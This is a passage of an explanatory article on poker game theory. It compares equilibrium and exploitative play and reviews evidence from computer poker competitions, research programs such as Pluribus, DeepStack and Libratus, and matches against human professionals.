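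In the last row, the second player sometimes calls with the second-worst card to catch bluffs made with the worst one. That call breaks even in equilibria where the third player bluffs with the worst card half the time. But this third player follows an equilibrium in which they bluff only with the second-worst card. Since the caller holds that card, the third player can't be bluffing, and the call always loses.

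*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) acknowledges that equilibrium play has no theoretical benefits with three players. Its program still uses an equilibrium strategy, chosen from a known family because it has the best worst-case result. That worst case assumes the other two players also choose strategies from the family, which real opponents have no reason to do.

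Equilibria are also harder to find with more than two players. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many solvers, is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still uses three-player Kuhn poker, which has 48 information sets, as a test game. Szafron and colleagues count about 5 × 10^17 information sets in three-player limit hold'em.

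### Pluribus

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm aimed to consistently beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em rather than to find an equilibrium. Their program, Pluribus, achieved this.

Pluribus first computed a blueprint strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself. This took eight days on a 64-core server that would have cost about $144 to rent. During a match it used the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. In later rounds it searched for a better strategy by looking ahead, but only part of the way through the hand. Beyond that point it assumed each player could choose among four strategies: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This discouraged unbalanced play, because a simulated opponent could switch to a strategy that exploited it. Pluribus did not adapt to the people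 it was playing.

In the main test, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm's one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 32 mbb/hand on average, with a standard error of 15. The copies had no information about who their opponents were and couldn't deliberately collude. But Pluribus had trained against copies of itself, so this table suited it better than a table of unfamiliar opponents would.

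These figures come from AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck on the results. *Playing the Player* (2025) objects that Pluribus lost chips before this adjustment, and describes AIVAT as a measure of how closely the program followed its own version of perfect play. Brown and Sandholm describe it as a way to reduce variance. The raw loss is weak evidence against the adjusted figures, because an unadjusted average over 10,000 hands would have a standard error of 50 mbb/hand even in the limit game, and no-limit pots can be far larger.

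Pluribus is evidence that self-play and search can produce strong six-player strategies, but not that these strategies are unexploitable. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge "the lack of known strong theoretical guarantees on performance in multiplayer games".

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that Pluribus's results may reveal little about pots that three or more players contest to the end. Most players fold early in six-player hold'em, so a large share of hands have only two players left after the first betting round.

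Commercial solvers have since extended similar calculations to full tables. Pitt (2026), in *More Powerful Than Ever*, reports that GTO Wizard can solve the first betting round for up to nine players, though it allows at most three of them to reach the flop. This usually takes about a second, while a comparable calculation used to take around 30 minutes. The output may be a good guide to play, but faster solving doesn't restore the two-player guarantee.

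### A house fee

Casinos and poker sites usually take a fee, known as the rake, from each pot, so the players together lose money. If two equally good players alternate seats, each loses half the fee on average. A fee averaging 100 mbb/hand would cost each of them 50 mbb/hand, as much as a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

A fixed charge per hand doesn't change anyone's best strategy, because the players pay it whatever they do. A percentage of the pot does. Take the final-round game again, with a pot and a bet of 1 unit each. The house now takes 5 percent of the final pot, after returning any uncalled bet. Calling a bluff wins 1.85 units instead of 2, and a successful bluff wins 0.95 instead of 1. The indifference conditions for the share of bluffs q and the calling rate c become

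1.85q − (1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 35.1 percent, and

0.95(1 − c) − c = 0, which gives c = 48.7 percent.

With the fee, the caller calls slightly less often, and the bettor bluffs with 54 percent of worthless hands instead of 50 percent. On average, the bettor collects 0.694 of the pot, the caller 0.218 and the house 0.088. If each player put in half the pot and they take turns in the two roles, each loses an average of 0.044 of the pot per hand.

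The fee also separates equilibrium play from safe play. The next table shows the bettor's average at two bluffing rates.

| Worthless hands bluffed | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (equilibrium) | 0.732 | 0.655 |
| 46% | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With a house fee, a caller who calls every bet costs the equilibrium bettor 0.039 units per hand without losing anything, because the extra calls send more money to the house. To guarantee 0.694 units, the bettor has to bluff less often than in equilibrium. Without a fee, the equilibrium bluffing rate also provides the guarantee.

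### Tournament prizes

In a cash game, twice as many chips are worth twice as much money. In most tournaments they aren't, because the winner ends up with every chip but only part of the prize money. Players usually convert chips to money with the Independent Chip Model (ICM), which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. To find the chance of finishing second, it removes each possible winner's chips in turn and applies the same rule to the remaining players.

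Suppose three players have equal stacks and the prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Each player's expected prize is $333,333. Two of them now bet everything on a coin toss. The winner has two thirds of the chips, worth

2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333,

and the loser gets nothing. Each therefore averages $291,667, a loss of $41,667, although the bet was fair in chips. The third player gains $83,333 by watching.

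*The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (Gilbert, 2009) proves that this holds generally in the model. A chip-fair bet between two players lowers both their expected prizes and raises everyone else's, as long as someone still in the tournament will win less than second prize. The result can fail when three or more players share the bet. It also doesn't apply once only two players remain, because both are guaranteed at least second prize and are competing only for the difference between first and second, so chips are again worth a constant amount under the model.

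These prizes also change the balance between bluffing and calling. Suppose each of the three players starts a hand with 30 chips. Two of them put 10 each into the pot, and on the final round one bets the remaining 20. The player facing the bet would have 20 chips after folding, worth $238,889 by ICM, or 60 after calling and winning, worth $583,333. A call is therefore right only if it wins at least 41 percent of the time, compared with one third if the player counted only chips.

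If the usual third of the bettor's bets are bluffs, each call loses an average of $44,444 in expected prize money. The caller should then fold every time, so the bettor can profit by bluffing more. If the bettor holds only unbeatable or worthless hands, the balanced share of bets that are bluffs rises from 33 to 41 percent, and the balanced calling rate falls from 50 to 43 percent.

ICM is itself an approximation because it ignores where players sit and who must post the next blind. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, measured the effect in a three-player model tournament with the same prizes, where players can only bet everything or fold. At equal stacks of 15 chips, they valued the dealer's position at $341,568 and the big blind's at $322,973, while ICM values both at $333,333. Strategies built on their values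 earned an average of $214 more per hand than strategies built on ICM. These figures come from a simplified game, so they show the direction of the error better than its size in a real tournament.

### Solving a smaller game

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve exactly, so many programs solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, that merges similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. For example, a program might treat a nine-high and a ten-high straight as the same hand. The resulting strategy can be an exact equilibrium of the smaller game and still be very exploitable in the real one.

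Suppose a caller in the final-round game has studied only pot-sized bets and calls half the time whatever the bet size. An opponent can bet ten times the pot with every unbeatable hand and never bluff. With those hands, the bettor wins 1 pot when the caller folds and 11 when the caller calls, an average of 6. Since half the bettor's hands are unbeatable, the bettor wins 3 pots per hand on average. If the caller always folded, the bettor could win at most 1 pot per hand.

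Something similar happened to leading no-limit programs. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested them with a method called local best response. It uses the program's strategy to calculate the exact probability of each hand the program could hold. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming that the program can fold only in direct response to that action and that nobody bets again. A true best response would win at least as much on average, so the method's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

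The table shows how much the method won, in mbb/hand. In the last two columns, it only checked or called until the final two rounds.

| Program | Calls and folds only | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

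All four programs were over four times as exploitable as a player who folds every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where less than 24 mbb/hand separated the top three in their matches. Their opponents there had no access to their strategies.

The programs' strategies nearly always covered pot-sized and all-in bets, so most of the losses in the middle column came from merged hands. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand separate but allowed only those two bet sizes. A full best response limited to the same sizes could win just 90 mbb/hand from it, but local best response still won 2,403 mbb/hand by using other sizes.

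Local best response can also miss weaknesses. When it could use only the bets this program had planned for, it lost 536 mbb/hand, even though a better strategy would have won. A good result against local best response therefore doesn't prove that a program is close to equilibrium.

Later programs reduced their reliance on abstractions by recalculating during the hand. Among two-player programs, Libratus solved the rest of the hand once little enough of it remained, while DeepStack looked ahead a limited distance and estimated the value of later situations from both players' ranges. Pluribus merged hands only in its calculations for future rounds, and it could compute a reply to an unexpected bet size. These methods address both sources of error, but the full no-limit game is too large to measure exactly how exploitable the programs remain.

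Limit hold'em is small enough that a strategy's exploitability can be measured. Bowling and colleagues report that the University of Alberta's competition program had an exploitability of 298 mbb/hand in 2007 and 106 in 2011. A 2012 program, CFR-BR, used the same merged hands as the 2011 program but searched for the strategy that was least exploitable in the full game. Its exploitability was 37, so an abstraction's equilibrium isn't necessarily the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows.

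Cepheus, the program that Bowling and colleagues used to solve the limit game, didn't merge strategically different hands. Its exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand is small enough to ignore in practice. Someone who played a perfect best response to it for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would play about 61 million hands and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind through bad luck.

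### Knowing a solution and playing it

Cepheus's strategy took up nearly 11 terabytes, so nobody could memorise it. Visitors to its website could inspect the strategy and play against the program. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results in half of those hands. In the other half, the top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand. This result doesn't show how well people can learn from a solver, since many visitors may never have studied the strategy.

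A player who remembers the right frequencies can still fail to play them. In the original final-round game, a bettor who means to bluff with half the worthless hands but actually bluffs with 40 percent has an exploitability of 0.05 pots per hand. The caller has to notice and fold more often to collect that amount, but forgetting to bet an unbeatable hand costs the bettor money immediately against a balanced caller.

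A player can also reproduce a solver's output perfectly in the wrong situation. A solver's strategy is calculated from an assumed starting range for each player, and the real opponent's range may be different. Suppose a caller has memorised the 50 percent calling rate for the final-round game, but the opponent reaches that round with unbeatable hands 80 percent of the time and bets every hand. Each call then loses 0.4 pots on average. In a complete equilibrium strategy, the caller's earlier play would have made up for this, because an opponent can't reach the final round with such a strong range without losing money in earlier rounds. A player who has memorised only the final round doesn't have that protection.

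## Which approach has won more in matches between programs?

In competitions between poker programs, the program that beats every opponent often doesn't win the most money. Whether equilibrium play or exploitation does better depends on how the organisers score the matches and how many weak programs enter.

### Two scoring rules

Most of the evidence comes from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. It began in 2006 with five teams playing two-player limit hold'em (Littman and Zinkevich, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*) and later added no-limit and multiplayer events. To reduce luck, the organisers have two programs play a fixed number of hands, erase both programs' memories, and then have them replay the same deals with the cards swapped (Rubin and Watson, *Computer poker*, 2011). This makes the comparison fairer, but it handicaps a program that learns during play, because it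 has to start learning again after the reset.

The competition has usually had two events for each game. The "total bankroll" event ranks programs by their average winnings against all opponents. The "instant run-off" event repeatedly removes the program that did worst and recalculates the results among the rest, until one is left.

An example in Kuhn poker shows how the two rules can produce different results. Suppose three programs play each other in pairs, with each program going first in half the hands of every match. The first plays the equilibrium strategy with a = 1/6. The second is a weak caller, which calls every bet with the jack as second player but otherwise plays the same equilibrium strategy. The third is an exploiter designed to beat the weak caller. As first player, it always bets the king and the queen and checks the jack. As second player, it follows the equilibrium. The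 table gives average winnings per hand in units of 1/72 of a chip.

| Program | Against equilibrium | Against exploiter | Against weak caller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | – | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Exploiter | −2 | – | +10 | +8 |
| Weak caller | −3 | −10 | – | −13 |

The exploiter wins the most in total, although it loses to the equilibrium program. Under the elimination rule, the weak caller drops out first, and the equilibrium program then beats the exploiter.

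The total also depends on which other programs enter. If two more copies of the equilibrium program join, the exploiter loses 2 to each and its total falls to +4. Each equilibrium program still has +5, because the copies break even against one another, so the exploiter drops from first place to fourth.

### The competitions of 2007 and 2008

Johanson and Bowling noted in 2009 that the winners of the last two total-winnings events had lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives the full results of the 2008 limit event, in which nine programs took part and each pair played 60,000 hands. The next table shows the top five programs' results in mbb/hand. The last two columns split each program's average between the two weakest entrants, GUS and Dr. Sahbak, and its other six opponents.

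| Program | Matches won and lost | All opponents | Two weakest | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS4-Beta | 4–4 | 201 | 704 | 33 |
| Hyperborean08-Online | 6–2 | 194 | 568 | 69 |
| Hyperborean08-Equilibrium | 8–0 | 181 | 521 | 67 |
| Ian Fellows | 6–2 | 163 | 500 | 50 |
| GGValuta | 6–2 | 159 | 473 | 54 |

GS4-Beta, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the most in total but lost to each of the other four programs in the table, by 20 to 36 mbb/hand. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium, from the University of Alberta, beat all eight opponents and won the elimination event, but came third in total winnings. Without the results against the two weakest programs, GS4-Beta would have had the lowest average of the five. Excluding only the results against Dr. Sahbak, one of those two, would have put it second, behind Hyperborean08-Online.

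This result does not show that adapting to opponents won more. The Carnegie Mellon team had built its earlier limit programs by approximating an equilibrium of a simplified game, so GS4-Beta was probably a near-equilibrium program too. Two such programs can win very different amounts from a weak player, depending on which equilibrium they approximate and how they simplify the game. Johanson and Bowling add that many top entrants exploited weaknesses their designers expected to be common, rather than weaknesses the programs had observed.

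In the 2008 no-limit event, ranking by average winnings and ranking by elimination put the top three programs in opposite orders. Tartanian2-Beta had the highest average, 1.378 small bets per hand, because it won 5.371 from the weakest entrant, Ballarat, and lost only about 0.6 to each of the others. BluffBot 3.0 averaged 1.023 and Hyperborean08 averaged 0.954. But the organisers decided this event by elimination. Ballarat went out first and Tartanian2-Beta second, and Hyperborean08 then won because it had beaten BluffBot by 0.109.

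The gap was even wider in the 2007 no-limit event, which also used elimination. BluffBot beat all nine of its opponents and won the event, averaging 1.6 chips per hand. Gomel1 lost to the top four finishers but averaged 12.7 chips per hand, because it took more than 50 chips per hand from each of the two weakest programs.

A program built on an approximate equilibrium could also lose badly to a weak opponent. Tartanian, the predecessor of Tartanian2-Beta, came second in 2007 but lost 42 chips per hand to PokeMinn, which came ninth out of ten. PokeMinn often made bets that didn't match the few sizes in Tartanian's simplified game. For example, Tartanian treated a bet of 144 chips before the flop as a pot-sized bet, though it was so large that treating it as all-in would have made more sense.

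### Later competitions

By 2010, some teams were writing a different program for each event. In limit hold'em, Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010) entered Hyperborean-TBR in the total-winnings event and Hyperborean-IRO in the elimination event. PULPO won the total-winnings event and Rockhopper won the elimination event. No program finished in the top three of both.

The Alberta team also looked for ways to exploit opponents without modeling each one. A team member described in IEEE Spectrum how its 2012 no-limit program often bet unusual amounts. Many programs could handle only a few standard bet sizes, so the new program won a lot of chips from the team's own earlier entries. The team used it in both events, presumably because it expected strong opponents to have the same weakness as weak ones. Hyperborean programs won three of that year's six events and Slumbot won two, according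 to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

In later no-limit competitions, a single program was more likely to win under both rules. The Robot Report says that Tartanian7 beat every opponent in 2014 by a statistically significant margin. In 2016 its successor, Baby Tartanian8, won the total-winnings event. *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) reported that it came third in the elimination event, but according to a correction, *ACPC 2016*, an error in generating the random deals had left the top programs with an effective sample of only two. After the organisers ran more matches, Baby Tartanian8 came first in that event too.

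Intermission won both no-limit events in 2017, but the scoring rule still made a large difference below first place. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* gives PokerBot5 an average of 327 across all opponents and Intermission 330, which is well within the margin of error. PokerBot5 came only fifth by elimination because it lost heavily to the four programs that outlasted it. The field of thirteen still included very weak programs, the worst three of which lost between 350 and 564 on average. One entrant may therefore have won both events because the top program was stronger, rather than because the easy opponents had disappeared.

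These results favour near-equilibrium play as a way to avoid losing to strong programs. They are less informative about adaptation because the entrants also differed in computing power and in how they simplified the game. A fairer comparison would let the same program adapt in some matches and not in others.

### AlphaExploitem with and without its memory

*AlphaExploitem* compares how eight trained copies of the program played with and without access to their records of earlier hands. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand, with the equilibrium strategy and a best response for comparison. "New" opponents use styles that the program hadn't faced in training.

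| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | Record hidden | Full record | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A separate program without memory, trained only against versions of itself, won about 0.5 from the training opponents in Leduc. Hiding the record is an imperfect control because AlphaExploitem never learned to play well without it. But it still did about as well as the equilibrium strategy or better with the record hidden, so the large gains seem to come from reading the opponent.

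AlphaExploitem won slightly more from the new Leduc opponents than from the familiar ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned general features of weak play. But the new opponents were also more exploitable. AlphaExploitem won 72 percent of what a best response would have won against the familiar opponents, and 60 percent against the new ones. In Kuhn poker, that share fell from about 94 percent to about half.

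In the Kuhn poker tests, the equilibrium strategy won exactly nothing from the "nit" and the "maniac", because in that game both styles erred only in how often they took each action. A best response would have won a quarter of a chip per hand from each.

Against the equilibrium strategy itself, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even but still lost slightly. The loss shrank as training went on.

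### StratFormer's average

Caen and colleagues tested their program, StratFormer, in Leduc hold'em against twelve opponents that weren't used in its training. The opponents represented six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. The researchers compared StratFormer with an equilibrium strategy on the same deals, in three trials of 3,000 hands per opponent.

StratFormer won more than the equilibrium strategy against eight of the twelve opponents, and its average gain across all twelve was 0.106 big blinds per hand. Most of this came from one opponent, the strong maniac, against which it gained 0.821. The average gain against the other eleven was 0.041. StratFormer did worst against the mild version of a player who calls too often, where it won 0.171 less than equilibrium play.

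StratFormer gained a little under a quarter of what a best response would have. These opponents lose almost nothing to an equilibrium player, so the possible gain from each is roughly its exploitability, which averaged 0.46.

Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer won 0.050 less than the equilibrium strategy did. If it gains an average of 0.106 over equilibrium play against weak opponents, it wins more overall when more than 32 percent of opponents are weak. Excluding the strong maniac from that average raises the threshold to 55 percent.

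To limit this loss, the researchers also trained StratFormer to imitate the equilibrium strategy, mainly against opponents that were hard to exploit. A version trained only to imitate best responses gained about as much from weak opponents, 0.102, but lost 0.101 to the equilibrium strategy. The comparison is approximate because the researchers tested this version over fewer hands.

In the two Leduc experiments, equilibrium play won more than a quarter of the available amount from AlphaExploitem's opponents but almost nothing from StratFormer's. The difference comes mainly from how the opponents were designed. AlphaExploitem's weak players make large mistakes, such as folding 95 percent of the time when facing a bet. StratFormer's opponents only chose actions with the wrong frequencies and made no mistakes that equilibrium play profits from automatically.

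### Language models that read their opponents

In *CEO-Poker*, a thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) tested whether a language model could combine safe and exploitative play in two-player no-limit hold'em. One part of the system scores the opponent's exploitability and its confidence in that score, both from 0 to 1. Two other parts each propose an action, one cautious and one exploitative. The exploitative proposal is weighted by the product of the two scores, so an exploitability of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 give it a weight of 40 percent.

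Li compared this system with two simpler ones based on the same language model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. The first saw only the current hand, and the second also received statistics about the opponent. Each system played 1,000 hands against each of seven simple programs, such as one that always calls and one that always raises. The table gives the reported winnings in chips per hand against three of these opponents and the average against all seven.

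| System | Always calls | Always raises | Always all in | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 703 | 276 | 647 | 213 |
| Model with opponent statistics | 263 | 1,683 | 1,432 | 590 |
| CEO-Poker | 800 | 882 | 1,383 | 571 |

The opponent statistics increased the model's average winnings but made it much worse against the player who always calls. Help with arithmetic increased winnings more than the statistics did. When Li also gave the systems an estimate of their chance of winning at showdown, the price of a call and similar figures, each system's average rose by more than 1,000 chips per hand. The opponent statistics added about 376 chips per hand with or without this help.

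One of the seven opponents checks when it can and folds to any real bet, so with blinds of 50 and 100 chips it can't lose more than 100 chips per hand. Yet Li reports that CEO-Poker with the extra figures won 1,577 chips per hand from it, while the near-equilibrium program Slumbot won a plausible 80. Li uses this comparison to argue that CEO-Poker exploits weak players far better than Slumbot does, but the two programs can't have been playing for the same stakes.

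The comparisons between language-model systems may have the same fault. Against this opponent, the model alone won 76 percent of hands and CEO-Poker without the extra figures won 75 percent, but their reported winnings were 477 and 189 chips per hand. Both amounts are impossible at those blinds.

Li also cites changes in CEO-Poker's play as evidence that it adapts. It voluntarily put money into 92 percent of pots against the player who always calls, but only 57 percent against the one who always goes all in. Slumbot's rate changed even more, from 55 percent to 4 percent, although the thesis describes its behaviour as comparatively stable. Any sensible fixed strategy plays fewer hands against someone who always goes all in, so these rates don't show that a program has adapted to its opponent.

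None of the systems beat Slumbot directly. The model alone lost 132 chips per hand, or about 1.3 big blinds, which is more than a player loses by folding every hand. CEO-Poker and the other improved versions finished closer to even. But each match lasted only 1,000 hands, so even with the smaller swings of limit hold'em, the standard error would be about 16 chips per hand. Either side could therefore have a substantial advantage despite a result near zero.

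### What unchanging opponents leave out

Nearly all the weak opponents in these experiments kept the same strategy throughout, so an exploiter could use an extreme strategy without being punished. The AlphaExploitem paper acknowledges that it didn't measure how the program performs when opponents change. Its only changing opponent was a Kuhn poker player that switched between two styles every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did.

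Tests against an equilibrium opponent don't fill this gap, because such an opponent doesn't punish wrong frequencies. StratFormer's small loss and AlphaExploitem's near break-even result against equilibrium strategies are therefore little evidence of how much either program could lose to an opponent who studied it. To measure that risk, the researchers would have to compute a best response to each program's adapted strategy, as Li and Huang did for theirs.

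Small games also make opponents easier to read. Leduc hold'em has only 936 information sets, so the same decisions recur often, and a player who nearly always raises stands out within a few hands. Li and Huang's experiments showed that subtler opponents are hard to read even in Leduc. In full no-limit hold'em, a program would see each situation far less often.

The experiments show that a program can recognise a crude style and win much more from it than equilibrium play does. They can't show how much an exploiter would win in practice, because the researchers chose the size of the opponents' mistakes and how often each kind of opponent appeared. Entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition are a better test in one respect, because other people built them to win. But the 2008 results depended on two very weak programs, and there is no reason to expect human players to have the same weaknesses.

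## Which approach has won more against and among human players?

Between 2007 and 2017, four programs built on approximate equilibria played two-player matches against professionals. The early programs lost or came close to breaking even, and the later ones won clearly. The table gives each program's result and its 95 percent margin of error in mbb/hand.

| Program | Game | Hands | Program's result | Margin of error |
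|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Limit | 3,990 | −10 | about 155 |
| Polaris, 2008 | Limit | about 6,000 | +32 | about 127 |
| Claudico, 2015 | No-limit | 80,000 | −92 | about 96 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | No-limit | 44,852 | +486 | 40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | No-limit | 120,000 | +147 | about 80 |

DeepStack's margin is the published figure. The others are estimates based on how much results vary between hands, and they do not account for any benefit from replaying the same cards.

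### Polaris

In July 2007, the University of Alberta's program Polaris played limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. One played a copy of the program on stage while the other played a second copy in a hotel room. The cards were reversed between the two games, so good cards for one human meant bad cards for the other, and the humans added their results. They played four sessions of 500 hands each. A combined difference of up to 25 small bets counted as a draw (a small bet equals the big blind).

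Polaris drew the first session, won the second by 92.5 small bets, and lost the last two by 82 and 57. Overall, the humans finished 39.5 small bets ahead. In *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the University of Alberta reports that this was not a statistically significant difference in skill.

Reversing the cards removes less of the effect of luck when the two humans have different styles. Eslami played aggressively and Laak cautiously, so they would have had different results even with identical cards. Johanson also gives results from DIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck further by using both players' cards, even in hands where someone folded. By that measure, Polaris was level in the first session and clearly ahead in the other three. Eslami said afterwards that he had played the best poker of his life and the humans had only just won.

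The Alberta team used different strategies in different sessions, a rare comparison of several approaches against the same people. A near-equilibrium strategy called "Mr. Pink" played the first and last sessions and lost 50 small bets in total. "Mr. Orange", which won the second session, was an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the winner of each pot gets a 7 percent bonus. It therefore contested marginal pots more readily, and Laak compared it to "a crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax". In the third session, the program chose among several strategies according to their results and lost 82 small bets. But luck produces a standard deviation of about 158 small bets over a 1,000-hand session, so these results don't show which of the three approaches is best.

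Johanson suspects that the humans' uncertainty about the program helped it in the first session. Eslami wondered aloud whether it was learning from his play. If it wasn't, he could test it for weaknesses with odd plays without losing much. By the last session, the humans knew they were facing Mr. Pink again and that it didn't learn.

In 2008, an improved Polaris played seven professionals from the coaching site Stoxpoker, including Hawrilenko. It won three matches, lost two and drew one (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). The match results in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a lead for Polaris of 195 small bets, or 32 mbb/hand. This lead would be statistically significant only if duplicate deals cut the margin of error by about three quarters.

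Harris reports that this Polaris also adapted, identifying which common strategy a human was using and switching its own strategy to counter it. It chose from five strategies, four of which the researchers had computed with altered payoffs, as they had Mr. Orange. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, later found that each of the five had an exploitability between 227 and 264 mbb/hand. A perfect opponent could therefore have won more than four times what a professional hopes to win, but each human had only 500 to 1,500 hands to find the weaknesses.

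### Claudico

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against each of four leading professionals. The organisers again used duplicate deals. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reports that Bjorn Li won $529,033 in play money, Doug Polk $213,671 and Dong Kim $70,491, while Jason Les lost $80,482. With blinds of $50 and $100, the professionals' combined lead was 92 mbb/hand.

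Carnegie Mellon University called the match a statistical tie because the lead was not quite large enough to be significant. The Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) describes Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, insisting it was a draw while Polk smiled and shook his head.

"Not significant" means that luck could explain the lead, not that the two sides were equally good. If results varied between hands as much as they did in the Libratus match two years later, the humans' lead was about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96. The best estimate is still that Claudico was losing at nearly twice the rate a professional hopes to win.

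### DeepStack

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries online in November and December 2016 and won 492 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 220. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) also report a luck-adjusted win rate of 486 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 40. Without the adjustment, they would have needed about 30 times as many hands for the same precision.

They used AIVAT, the method that Brown and Sandholm later applied to Pluribus. Suppose DeepStack estimates before the last shared card that it will win an average of 3 big blinds, and the card raises that estimate to 10. AIVAT treats the difference of 7 as luck and subtracts it from the result. It makes a similar correction for DeepStack's own random choices, because their probabilities are known. These corrections average zero over many hands, so they don't favour either side. If DeepStack's estimates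 are poor, AIVAT removes less of the luck.

The adjustment made a large difference to individual results. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb/hand in chips, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70, with a margin of error of 119. He did best of the eleven players who finished all 3,000 hands, and was the only one DeepStack didn't beat by a statistically significant margin. Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, lost an estimated 212.

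DeepStack's average win probably overstates how well it would do against the best players. Two of the eleven finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/hand, more than if they had folded every hand. Only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so anyone who fell behind had little reason to keep concentrating. Players could also play up to four hands at once. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, add that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game.

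### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, played four specialists in January 2017: Jimmy Chou, Daniel McCauley, and Les and Kim, who had both played Claudico. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days, again with duplicate deals. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000 and could earn a share of another $120,000 by doing better than the lowest scorer of the four.

Libratus won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) against its human opponents and beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand.

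The professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. In the first two betting rounds, the program usually followed a precomputed strategy that covered a limited number of sizes. It treated any other bet as a similar size that the strategy did cover. Treating a $101 bet as $100 matters little, but the right response to $150 may be quite different. A player who found a size that Libratus handled badly could keep using it.

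Libratus repaired these gaps overnight, and the professionals' search for weaknesses helped determine which it repaired first. It chose several first-round bet sizes that they had used often that day and that were far from any size it already covered. It then computed an equilibrium response to each and added the finished responses to its strategy by morning.

This differs from opponent modelling because Libratus didn't estimate which hands the professionals were betting or how often they bluffed. It computed responses that would hold up against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm say that "to a first approximation" it did no exploitation. The exception was a riskier type of repair, calculated without the usual alternative bet size, which Libratus used only if the opponent bet the new size most of the time.

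In the last two betting rounds, Libratus computed a new response to the exact size of each bet. In a small test game, this method reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/hand. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so the professionals had to keep adjusting.

This could look to the professionals as if the program was adapting to them. Digital Trends reports that Les thought Libratus kept changing its overall strategy. Chou called it "a tougher version of us".

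### How much more could a program have won?

The Libratus match is strong evidence that near-equilibrium play beats human specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em. The specialists had 20 days and a financial incentive to find an exploit, but still lost. Pluribus later beat professionals at six-player tables, also without adapting to them.

These matches don't show that equilibrium play wins the most. If a best response could have won another 100 mbb/hand from the four specialists' bluffing and calling mistakes, Libratus would have collected little of that money, and its result would have looked the same. To compare the two approaches, researchers would have had to play an exploitative program against the same people.

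The rules also suited equilibrium play, with two players, no house fee, and 200 big blinds for each player at the start of every hand. Most people play at larger tables and pay a fee, so the two-player guarantee doesn't hold for them.

### How far people stray from equilibrium

The matches also partly measure how far human players are from equilibrium. The value of the game is zero over both seats, so a player's average loss to an equilibrium strategy equals the expected value they lose through mistakes. DeepStack and Libratus only approximate an equilibrium, so their results estimate this loss roughly.

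The four best finishers against DeepStack lost between 70 and 170 mbb/hand by AIVAT's estimate, and the specialists lost 147 to Libratus. In limit hold'em, the best fifth of visitors to the Cepheus website lost 87 mbb/hand. All these losses exceed the 50 mbb/hand that a professional hopes to win. This makes Zolotow's view that players make few pure mistakes look doubtful, at least for two-player games with deep stacks.

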